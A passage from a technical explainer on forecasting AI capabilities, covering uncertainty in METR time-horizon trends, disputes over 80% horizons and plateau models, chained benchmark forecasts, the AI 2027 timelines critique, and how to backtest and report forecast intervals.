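to the straight line, where x is the release date in years. Subtracting 1 keeps the average height of the seven points unchanged.

With seven points, the standard error of c is 0.26. If c equals one standard error, the trend speeds up from 2.2 doublings a year at the oldest model to 3.8 at the newest, so the doubling time falls from 5.4 months to 3.2. Yet at all seven dates the curve is within 0.32 doublings of the straight line, a difference a forecaster could easily mistake for noise.

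Three years after the newest model, x is 4.5 years from the average date and the gap has grown to 5 doublings, or a factor of about 31. The straight line's standard error there is only 1.03 doublings. With c equal to minus one standard error, the forecast would be about 31 times lower than the straight line's. The interval around the straight line contains neither curve's forecast because its formula sets c to exactly zero.

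A leave-one-out score doesn't remove this problem, because it tests how well a curve predicts a missing data point when similar points remain on both sides. The four shapes agree closely there, so they get similar scores, and the score includes no data from the years in which they would disagree.

Halving the standard error of c would take about four times as many AI models from the same three years. Doubling the length of the period while keeping the number of models the same would reduce it to a quarter, provided one smooth curve describes the whole period.

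The data contain so little information about curvature that a Bayesian forecast depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. Moss also tried a curve that reaches an infinite horizon on a finite date. The data hardly changed his prior distribution for that date, so the forecast would have mostly reflected his own assumption.

One of Moss's readers later refitted the model, adding a layer for error in the human times and trying a straight trend with one break. The break fell in early 2024, and the slope after it was almost eight times as steep as before. The reader then combined the trends with and without the break according to how well they predicted the data, giving 64% of the weight to the one with the break. The reader considered this a slight preference, since the two fitted almost equally well.

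An eightfold increase is also hard to reconcile with the 40% Epoch found for October 2024. One possible reason is that METR's January update gives the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 nearly identical horizons, 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. A line fitted mostly to those two models is almost flat, so nearly any later growth looks like a huge acceleration.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. He distinguished two meanings of an 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds on 80% of attempts across all tasks of that length, easy and hard.

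The marginal horizon is shorter at an 80% success rate. Suppose an AI model has an 80% chance of success on a 20-minute task of average difficulty. Its chance is 97% on a task that is easier by 2.2 units of log-odds and 31% on one that is harder by the same amount. If the three kinds of task are equally common, the model succeeds on only 69% of 20-minute tasks, so its marginal 80% horizon is shorter than 20 minutes. At a 50% success rate, the gains and losses cancel, so the two definitions agree.

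For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's published figure was about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR was reporting something close to the typical horizon, but that users need the marginal one.

METR's staff replied that their curve is closer to the marginal definition. They fit it to every attempt at tasks of a given length, so the hard tasks already lower it, and they never calculate an average difficulty for each length. For the newest model in the comparison, apparently Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's typical and marginal values were about 110 and 5 minutes.

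Moss conceded that he was wrong to equate METR's figure with the typical horizon. He did not accept that it was the marginal horizon either, because that requires averaging over the random differences between tasks, which METR doesn't do explicitly. METR's staff have the better argument here, because a curve fitted directly to average success rates can approximate that average without a separate calculation, provided the logistic shape is close enough.

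A statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal horizon is the right target, but had built another Bayesian model whose 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's. The statistician thought this was probably because Moss uses a single measure of spread for all tasks. Many task lengths are researchers' estimates, and errors in those estimates look like real differences in difficulty, which inflates the spread and shortens the marginal horizon. The statistician's model calculated its horizons using only tasks with measured human times.

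The 80% horizon depends strongly on how the analyst treats noisy task lengths, and the tenfold error in Moss's title is not established. The effect on his forecasts is smaller. Moss estimates it at no more than about a year, but in his linear model the marginal definition delays a one-month 80% horizon by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the same kind of data support a slowdown. Their simplest curve is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

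h = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

The sigmoid fit uses METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth in hours per year starts to slow, is 6 June 2025. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at that point. METR estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released shortly before that date, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released shortly after, so the ceiling must have been between three and four hours.

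The sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimizing squared errors in the horizons themselves, whereas METR minimizes squared errors in their logarithms. An error of 5 minutes is about 3% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon but more than 150 times GPT-2's, so the sigmoid can fit the early models very badly while barely increasing its typical error.

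Measurement error is another reason to prefer logarithms. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is about 42 times as wide in minutes as its interval for the original GPT-4, but the two have similar widths on a logarithmic scale. A fair fit in minutes would give GPT-5.1-Codex-Max roughly 1/1,800 of GPT-4's weight. Ge and colleagues gave every model the same weight, so the newest and least certain horizons largely determined the curve.

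They also proposed a model with two components:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base component represents what an AI model can do without extended reasoning, and the reasoning component adds to it only in models trained for extended reasoning. Each follows its own sigmoid over time. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then at a gradually falling rate, and levels off after the last inflection. In their view, reasoning took over just as base models were slowing down, which made overall growth look exponential for longer. Another breakthrough of similar size could extend the growth again.

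In the fitted version, the base component has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning component has its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

Ge and colleagues also fitted this model with exponential components. METR's curve is a limiting case of that version, with γ₂ close to zero, so it should be able to fit the horizons at least as well. But its mean squared error was more than eight times as large, probably because they fitted it to the individual passes and failures, while METR's line is fitted to the horizons themselves. Their ranking therefore reflects how they fitted each curve as well as its shape, and they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative and say that the data alone cannot rule out either view.

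Later AI models are evidence against the single sigmoid. METR had already estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes in December 2025, which is above the implied ceiling, although the lower end of the interval was 110 minutes. It later estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's new task collection tends to give longer horizons for recent models, but even raising the ceiling by 55%, as much as GPT-5's estimate rose, would put it at only about five hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours.

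The two-component model is harder to reject. The latest entry in METR's list of horizons dates from May 2026, before the forecasts were expected to diverge. Opus 4.6's horizon was probably far above both forecasts, but a forecaster could refit the model with that horizon and get a higher ceiling and a later plateau. A predicted plateau that moves each time a stronger AI model appears is of little use for forecasting, even if growth does eventually level off.

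The task collection could also make the trend appear to plateau. If a series of much stronger models were all reported to have time horizons of at least 16 hours, and a forecaster entered each as exactly 16 hours, a sigmoid would fit the points very well even if the models' abilities were still growing exponentially.

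## Forecasts that chain several fitted relations

Some forecasts chain several fitted relations. For example, a forecaster may extrapolate a trend in the general capability of AI models, then use a second relation to convert the predicted capability into a benchmark result or the date of a milestone. Each added relation introduces its own error, but a chained forecast can still be more accurate than direct extrapolation if its relations are fitted to more data.

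### How error passes along a chain

Let ẑ be the capability score that a trend predicts for a future date, and let g be the fitted curve that converts scores into benchmark results. The forecast is ŷ = g(ẑ), and to first order

variance of ŷ ≈ g′(ẑ)² × (variance of ẑ) + v

Here g′(ẑ) is the slope of the second curve at the predicted score. The last term, v, is the second relation's own error, which combines the uncertainty in the curve with the scatter of AI models around it.

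Benchmark results run from 0% to 100%, so forecasters usually choose a sigmoid:

g(z) = σ(α(z − D))

D is the score at which a model gets 50%, and α sets the steepness. The slope of this curve is αy(1 − y), where y is the benchmark result. It is largest at 50% and almost zero near either end. Suppose the predicted score has a standard error worth 0.5 units of log-odds. Ignoring v, its effect on the forecast is:

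| Predicted result | Standard error (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 | 2% to 12% |
| 50% | 12.5 | 27% to 73% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 77% to 96% |
| 98% | 1.0 | 95% to 99% |

The ranges come from moving the score 1.96 standard errors each way and reading the results off the sigmoid. At a predicted 90%, the first-order formula gives 81% to 99% instead, so it's better to pass the ends of the score's range through the curve.

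Near the flat ends of the curve, an error in the score barely changes the predicted result, but the error remains. If the trend runs a year ahead of reality, the forecast reaches every threshold a year too early, however narrow the range of results on any one date. The flat ends also magnify errors when a forecaster infers a score from a benchmark result. An error of two percentage points in the result shifts the implied score by 0.08 units of log-odds at 50%, but by about 1 unit at 98%.

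The formula assumes that the two links have independent errors, but they often don't, because both links use the same capability scores. If every score is ten points too high, the trend rises by ten points and the second curve shifts by ten points, so the benchmark forecast stays the same. Separate error margins for the two links would both include this error, even though it cancels out in the forecast.

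### Agent forecasts from February 2025

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted how AI agents would do on three benchmarks. Agents fix bugs in real software in SWE-bench Verified, do cybersecurity exercises in Cybench, and work on the machine-learning research problems that METR also uses in RE-Bench.

Pimpale and colleagues call a direct prediction from release date or training computation "one-step", and a prediction that passes through a capability score "two-step". These terms are distinct from one-step and two-step fitting, which are ways of estimating the curves.

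With x as the release date or the logarithm of computation, the direct route is

y = σ(ax + b)

and the chain is

z = cx + d, then y = σ(ez + f)

Substituting the chain's first equation into the second gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is the same kind of curve that the direct route fits. The chain therefore can't capture a shape that the direct route would miss, and any advantage must come from the data. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to frontier models but fitted the sigmoid to all available models, because they expected the relation between capability and results to be the same for weaker models.

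They tried two capability scores, Elo and PC-1. Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two AI answers. PC-1 combines benchmark results, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. Both scores are themselves estimates from earlier fits.

For a backtest, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each route to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. The typical errors for frontier models on six general benchmarks, in percentage points, were:

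| Route | From computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using Elo as an intermediate step cut the error by about a quarter when the chain started from release date, but raised it by two-thirds when the chain started from computation. The evidence is weak because there were few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months. The best of six routes on one set of data will also tend to do worse on new data.

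The typical error was 8.0 points even when the actual Elo rating was supplied. That test covered all models instead of only the frontier, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that over such short periods most of the chain's error came from its second fitted relation.

Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for the agent forecasts because almost every public frontier model has a rating. They made separate forecasts for low and high "elicitation", the effort that goes into tools, prompts and extra computation to get the best out of a model. The intervals come from 10,000 bootstrap samples:

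| Benchmark | January 2026, low / high elicitation | Target | Forecast date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% / 87% | 90%, high elicitation | March 2026 | October 2025 – September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% / 66% | 90%, high elicitation | December 2026 | April 2026 – April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 / no forecast | 1, the expert baseline | December 2026 | August 2025 – May 2033 |

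They needed two forecasts because the same model can score very differently with different agent software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with their simple agent software and 62% with the best public version. Its Elo rating is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the second link, from Elo to benchmark score, and a better Elo trend would not reduce it.

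The RE-Bench interval is almost eight years wide. Only eight models had scores, and the best reached 0.51 on a scale with an assumed ceiling of 1.67, so the data covered only the lower part of the sigmoid.

The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was close but probably a little too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the forecast for January. The forecast may have been too high because it assumed a ceiling of 100%, which models can't reach if some tasks are faulty. The low-elicitation forecast of 54% looks much too low, although Anthropic's agent software differed from the simple version behind that forecast.

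Progress on RE-Bench seems to have been faster than the central forecast. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, passed most of its attempts at four of the five problems in METR's tests, although passing is not the same as scoring 1. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they fitted them mostly to models that predated the rise of reasoning training.

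### A single scale for many benchmarks

One benchmark can't follow progress for long, because early models all score near zero and later ones near the ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale with the model

result of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the AI model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its steepness. A single fit to 1,324 results for 179 models estimated all 253 parameters. This puts the models on one scale, so two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' results link their benchmarks. Shifting or stretching the scale would not change the fit, so the WinoGrande benchmark is fixed at difficulty 0 and steepness 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

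Frontier capability has risen by 0.55 units a year since 2023, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending this trend by three years gives about 4.4 units in October 2028.

The forecast's interval reflects only part of the scale's own estimation error. It appears to come from an ordinary regression of the fitted capabilities on release date. As with time horizons, such a regression picks up independent errors in the capabilities but misses an error that tilts the whole trend. The error bars that Ho and colleagues draw on each capability can't be used as standard errors, because they measure sensitivity, showing how far one capability can move before the misfit grows by 5%.

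A separate check gives some idea of the missing uncertainty. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, refitted the scale each time, and got slopes between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of cases. If this variation were independent of the regression error, the combined interval would run from about 0.40 to 0.70. This is only a rough guide because the two sources overlap and the spread depends on how many benchmarks were dropped.

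The choice of period matters more. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the slope to 0.42 and the forecast for 2028 to about 3.8 units. Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that it would have slightly underestimated the following year. Their method for detecting such accelerations is not very reliable, since its false positive rate averaged 38% on simulated data with no acceleration.

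To make the scale easier to interpret, they added another link, from capability to METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit is good, with an R² of 0.85, and together with the capability trend it implies that the horizon doubles about every four months. But each unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, so the difference between 4.5 and 3.8 units in 2028 changes the forecast horizon by a factor of 13.

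The published forecast for October 2028 is a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, so 17 would be about 70 working weeks. The interval is nearly symmetric, which is odd for a quantity that grows exponentially with the score. Even if the present capability and the link to horizons were known exactly, applying the slope's interval of 0.45 to 0.67 over three years would give about 6 to 64 weeks. The upper end of the published interval is therefore probably much too low. With the longer data series, the central forecast would be about 1.3 weeks, which is below the published interval.

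### From training loss to accuracy

AI developers can often predict a model's training loss from scaling laws, but users care about what the model can do. A natural way to forecast that is to predict loss from computation, then predict accuracy on a task from loss.

The second link, from loss to accuracy, can be very steep. Suppose accuracy follows a sigmoid that rises from 27% to 73% as the loss falls from 2.05 to 1.95. Near the middle, a 1% error in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy by about 10 percentage points. A 0.2% error, like that of Marin's Delphi forecast, would change it by about two points. If accuracy on a task is still at chance level, the data may not show where the steep part begins.

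Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, studied a closely related chain for multiple-choice questions. In place of loss, they used a score based on the probability that the model gives to the right answer:

score = −(1 − probability of the right answer)², averaged over questions

This score can improve even when accuracy does not change. If the probability of the right answer rises from 10% to 30% but another answer remains more likely, the model still gets the question wrong, although its score rises from −0.81 to −0.49.

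Wu and Lo evaluated 56 models and sorted the questions by difficulty. For models below the point where accuracy starts to rise sharply, scores on easy questions rose and then fell as computation increased, while scores on hard questions fell and then rose. The two patterns roughly cancelled out, so overall performance looked flat.

Their forecast used only models below the take-off point. They fitted one polynomial to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, extended both, and averaged them, then converted the average into accuracy with a straight line. On three sets of questions, this predicted the later rise in accuracy better than a sigmoid fitted directly to accuracy.

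The second link is stronger, because the relation between score and accuracy was almost linear and a line fitted to weak models also worked for strong ones. The first link is more doubtful. Wu and Lo chose a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy questions and a second-degree one for the hard questions after seeing the patterns they wanted to capture, and they identified the take-off point by eye from the full data. A forecaster who had only the weak models might have chosen differently. High-degree polynomials can also change direction sharply outside the range of the data they were fitted to. Part of the success came from averaging an overestimate with an underestimate.

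### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The scenario's timelines model predicts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler version of the model starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025. It extends the horizon until it reaches the length a superhuman coder would need, then adds the time needed to make the system cheap and fast. It also accounts for AI speeding up AI research. The forecasters drew most of the inputs at random from ranges they had chosen and repeated the calculation many times.

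One link in this chain, the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, rests on judgment rather than data because nobody has observed such a coder. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated ten years of work, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic estimated a month and a half. Their estimates are more than six doublings apart, or over two years at the model's starting rate of one doubling every 4.5 months.

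The shape of the trend matters even more. The model gave 45% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes t₁ months and each later one takes d times as long as its predecessor, n doublings take

t₁(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d) months

When d is below 1, this sum never exceeds t₁/(1 − d), so the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and no help from AI in research, the formula gives:

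| d | Months to 16 doublings | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 72 | never |
| 0.95 | 50 | 90 |
| 0.92 | 41 | 56 |
| 0.90 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.85 | 28 | 30 |

Sixteen doublings would take the horizon from 15 minutes to about eight working years.

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued in a detailed critique that the forecasters had little justification for this curve and had given d no uncertainty, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. The starting horizon had no uncertainty either, despite METR's wide error bars. The table suggests that omitting the uncertainty in d was far more serious. Halving the starting horizon adds only one doubling, which takes less than a month at the end of the 0.90 curve, while changing d from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 14 months.

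For the same reason, titotal pointed out, the date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. The model would predict the same date even if AI could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work in 2025. Another objection was that the model fitted the past poorly when run backwards.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters accept that many curves fit the past data, and that the recent speed-up is weak evidence for their own curve. Their main argument, which Kwa and colleagues also make, is that an AI able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. They also argue that the skills needed for long projects, such as planning and noticing mistakes, carry over from one long task to another, which should make later doublings easier. As for the 15 nanoseconds, they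 say that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling.

The argument from infinite horizons is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. The forecasters concede that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before horizons become infinite. Lifland's own estimates of the difficulty of successive doublings implied that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons. He kept the curve for its simplicity and moved the median of d to 0.92. The value of d is therefore still mostly a judgment, and the width of the forecast depends on how much uncertainty the forecaster assigns to d.

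The critique also exposed a programming error in another link. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway between these points, the program used their geometric mean, 3.06. Lifland had meant to use the geometric mean of the gains above 1, which were 0.1 and 7.5, giving a multiplier of 1.87. Correcting this moved the median date by nine months. Together, the fixes prompted by titotal and another critic, and a few of the forecasters' own, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

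AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding (the new "automated coder" milestone) about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it forecasts less help from AI before then.

The new model is still very sensitive to d. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing d alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative is easier to check because it has 8 parameters instead of 33. But leaving out a parameter often amounts to fixing it at a single value, so a simpler model can also give too narrow a range.

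The forecasts moved earlier again in the first quarter of 2026. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. These are personal forecasts and can differ from the model's output. In January, Lifland's forecast was about a year and a half later than his model's.

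### When a chain beats a direct forecast

A chain has the advantage when the benchmark is new but the capability score has a long history. Suppose a score covers 13 frontier models, released every three months over three years, and rises by 1.5 units of log-odds a year. The models scatter around its trend by 0.20 units, and results on a new benchmark scatter around the score by another 0.22. For a forecast one year after the newest model, the standard errors of the trend are:

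| Models tested on the new benchmark | Direct forecast | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| The five newest frontier models | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 15 strong and weak models, including those five | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| All 13 frontier models | 0.24 | 0.24 |

In the first row, the chain benefits from the longer history of the capability score. The benefit is much larger in the second row, where the weaker models (spread over three units of capability) help fit the second link, although they don't help fit a trend in frontier results. In the last row, both routes use the same models, so the chain has no advantage. This option is often unavailable because developers have withdrawn the older models or those models score zero on a hard new benchmark.

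Results from Ho and colleagues also support using a score that combines many benchmarks. Their combined score predicted METR's horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks with enough data.

The chained forecast also depends on the second relation staying the same for future models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability implied, and some Gemini models did worse. If developers increasingly train their models for one kind of task, results on that task will diverge from the general score. A trend fitted directly to the task's results includes a steady drift of this kind, but a chain with a fixed second relation leaves it out. Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own results may work better when such specialization is a serious problem.

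## Testing and reporting forecast intervals

The *coverage* of a forecasting method is the share of its intervals that contain the true outcome. If a method's 95% intervals are well calibrated, about one outcome in 20 will fall outside them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, concludes that too few forecasts about AI have resolved to check coverage this way. Until more do, forecasters can only test their methods on past data and simulations, and report their results so that others can check them later.

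### Testing on the latest data

To test a method on past data, the forecaster hides part of the data, fits the method to the rest, and checks whether the intervals contain the hidden values. The hidden part should be the most recent, because the real forecast will also extend past the end of the data and hiding random points mostly tests interpolation.

Suppose the trend in the seven-model example has the slight upward curve described earlier. A straight line fitted to the other six models misses the middle one by 0.3 doublings, which looks like ordinary scatter, but a line fitted to the first five misses the newest by 0.9. Nguyen and Fithian cross-validate success curves that don't use release dates, so good scores support the horizons but not a forecast by date.

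The forecaster should repeat the test from several past dates, using only the data available on each date. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes and later, with new tasks, at 214 minutes. A backtest that starts in late 2025 should use the 137-minute estimate.

A few successful backtests are weak evidence that forecast intervals have their stated coverage. With the one-doubling tilt described earlier, a nominal 95% interval for the slope contained the true value only 77% of the time. Five independent forecasts with that coverage would all succeed 27% of the time. Five successes in a row are compatible with coverage as low as 55%, and it would take 59 in a row to show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95%.

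Overlapping backtests provide even less evidence. If one forecast of the newest of the seven models uses the first five and another uses the first six, their errors have a correlation of 0.82, because the forecasts share five data points and the outcome. Predicting only the next model each time avoids this correlation if the trend is linear, but it tests only half a year of extrapolation. If progress speeds up in 2024, all six forecasts made in 2022 and 2023 will be too low for the same reason, so they are not six independent failures.

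Simulations can supply thousands of independent tests. The forecaster chooses the true parameters, generates raw data, runs both fits and the extrapolation, and counts how often the interval contains the true value. With 1,000 rounds, an estimated coverage of 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. This is enough to detect common mistakes, such as using a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 2.57 with seven points, which lowers the coverage to 89%. Garre and colleagues found misleading standard errors this way in simulations of microbial growth. But a simulation that generates exponential growth can't test whether real progress is exponential, so backtests are still needed.

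### Bias and accuracy factors

Microbiologists usually check a growth model against experiments that they didn't use to fit it, preferably on real food. They summarize the result with two numbers that Tom Ross proposed in the 1990s:

bias factor = 10^(Σ log₁₀(predicted/observed)/n)

accuracy factor = 10^(Σ |log₁₀(predicted/observed)|/n)

Suppose a model predicts growth rates of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.30 per hour for three foods, and the observed rates are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20. The ratios of predicted to observed rates are 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5. The bias factor is 1.13, so the predictions are 13% too high on average. The accuracy factor is 1.31, so a typical prediction is off by 31% in either direction. Both factors are necessary, because a model that predicts double one observed rate and half another has a bias factor of 1, which indicates no average bias, but an accuracy factor of 2.

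Gowda, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Model for Listeria monocytogenes in RTE Meats*, applied these factors to ready-to-eat beef, pork and poultry. They collected 731 growth curves, kept the 596 that met their quality criteria, and randomly chose 480 to fit the model and 116 to test it. For the growth rate, the bias factor was 0.95, which they class as good, and the accuracy factor was 1.50, the highest value they accept. The lag was much harder to predict, with an accuracy factor of 2.23. The predicted lags were also 7% too long on average, which is dangerous because growth can start sooner than predicted.

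Predicting the test curves was probably easier than predicting growth in a new product would be. The curves came from about 76 publications, roughly eight from each, so a random split puts curves from the same laboratory and product in both groups. Holding out whole publications would be a stricter test. Gowda and colleagues also removed the poor curves before the split, so the test set contained none. They replaced predictions of zero growth with 0.0003 per hour because the logarithm of zero doesn't exist. One such replacement, compared with an observed rate of 0.03 per hour, would lower the bias factor by 4%.

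Neither factor can be used to test an interval. Two models with the same accuracy factor of 1.5 can have very different stated margins of error, and the only way to find out which one is overconfident is to count the outcomes that fall inside those margins.

### How time-horizon forecasts have done

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the doubling time of AI time horizons at about seven months. Following the line in the accompanying paper back from its mid-2029 forecast gives a prediction for each later model, accurate to about 20% because the 2029 date is rounded:

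| AI model | Release | Predicted 50% horizon | METR's estimate | Predicted/measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.4 h | 2.3 h | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 h | 4.8 h | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 h | 12 h | 0.22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | spring 2026 | 3 to 3.5 h | at least 16 h | about 0.2 or less |

The first three models give a bias factor of 0.39, far outside the range that microbiologists accept for growth rates. Every prediction was too low, and the error grew.

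Whether an interval would have contained these outcomes depends on the type of interval. METR reports that horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after the paper. A seven-month doubling time implies a 2.4-fold rise, and the shortest doubling time in the published 95% interval, 166 days, implies a 3.1-fold rise. But that is a confidence interval for the slope, while the sixfold rise compares single measurements that each have a large error. A 95% prediction interval for one horizon, estimated from the line's fit and the models' release dates, extends up to a factor of about 3.5 above and below the forecast. It contains GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 but not Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

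Even the Opus 4.6 result isn't decisive. METR's interval for that model is very wide, and Lee cautions that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. Correcting for noisy human times gives an estimate of 7.6 hours, which would fall inside the prediction interval. The four models are also closer to one piece of evidence than to four, since they were tested on the same task collection and came out within a year of each other. Together they make it likely that progress was faster than the 2025 line, but they can't establish the coverage of METR's method.

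In January 2026, METR still counted the long-run slope among the paper's successes. The slope still describes 2019 to 2025 well, but it was much too slow as a forecast for the following year.

Expert forecasts had a similar problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants predicted the longest 80% horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median and within 10% of the experts', more than seven months before the year ended.

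The experts' median implies a doubling time of 216 days from the start of the survey, almost the same as METR's 2025 trend. The 131-day doubling time since 2023 would have given 5.8 hours. About half of all outcomes should exceed a well-chosen median, so one high outcome isn't evidence enough that the panel is badly calibrated. Testing calibration would require each forecaster's interval on many questions.

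Another survey question should be more informative. The median expert expects an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects it by 2028. Starting from Mythos Preview in May 2026, the 131-day trend reaches eight hours in November 2026 and the 207-day trend in February 2027.

### Outcomes since September 2026

Newer measurements don't automatically settle older forecasts, because the tasks can change. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues used longer tasks along with more open-ended ones, Newsroom America reports. After an earlier change of tasks, in January 2026, METR couldn't directly compare growth rates over the whole period. A forecaster should name the task collection that will decide the outcome and say what happens if METR never publishes a figure. For example, METR's list had no estimates for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

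According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents on real research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If we place each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint and draw METR's success curve through each month's two rates, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, because the curve became shallower.

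These figures are rough because only two points determine the curve and the 80% horizons lie far below both groups. They are consistent with Naam's claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons inside OpenAI have grown far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart. Naam concludes that the charts are wrong about AI's real capabilities. The OpenAI data are good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do in practice, but they don't test whether METR's trend predicted METR's own measurements. The 2025 forecast of those measurements was too low.

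### What to publish with a forecast

A published forecast should state which sources of error its interval includes, so that readers can allow for the ones it omits. Most intervals cover noise in the raw data and some scatter between groups, but omit shared error, the choice of curve and future changes.

The forecast should also give the confidence interval and the prediction interval separately, so that readers don't mistake one for the other. In the seven-model example, the trend's 95% confidence interval would contain a newly measured horizon only 60% of the time in the middle of the data, 79% at the date of the newest model, and 92% three years later.

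The data window needs a start date, an end date and a rule for which models count. The forecaster should explain these choices and give the result for at least one other reasonable window. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarizes a heavily redacted METR study of Anthropic from November 2026. The study estimates that AI capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A fit that ends in October 2025 can't include this change, and a forecaster with only public data might not see the same change because the estimate also uses unreleased models.

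Publishing the raw data is best for reuse because other researchers can then change the first fit. Besiroglu and colleagues had to read the Chinchilla paper's data off a chart before they could find the error in the paper's intervals. If the raw data must stay private, the forecaster can publish the estimates from the first fit, the parameters from the second, and the covariance matrix for each.

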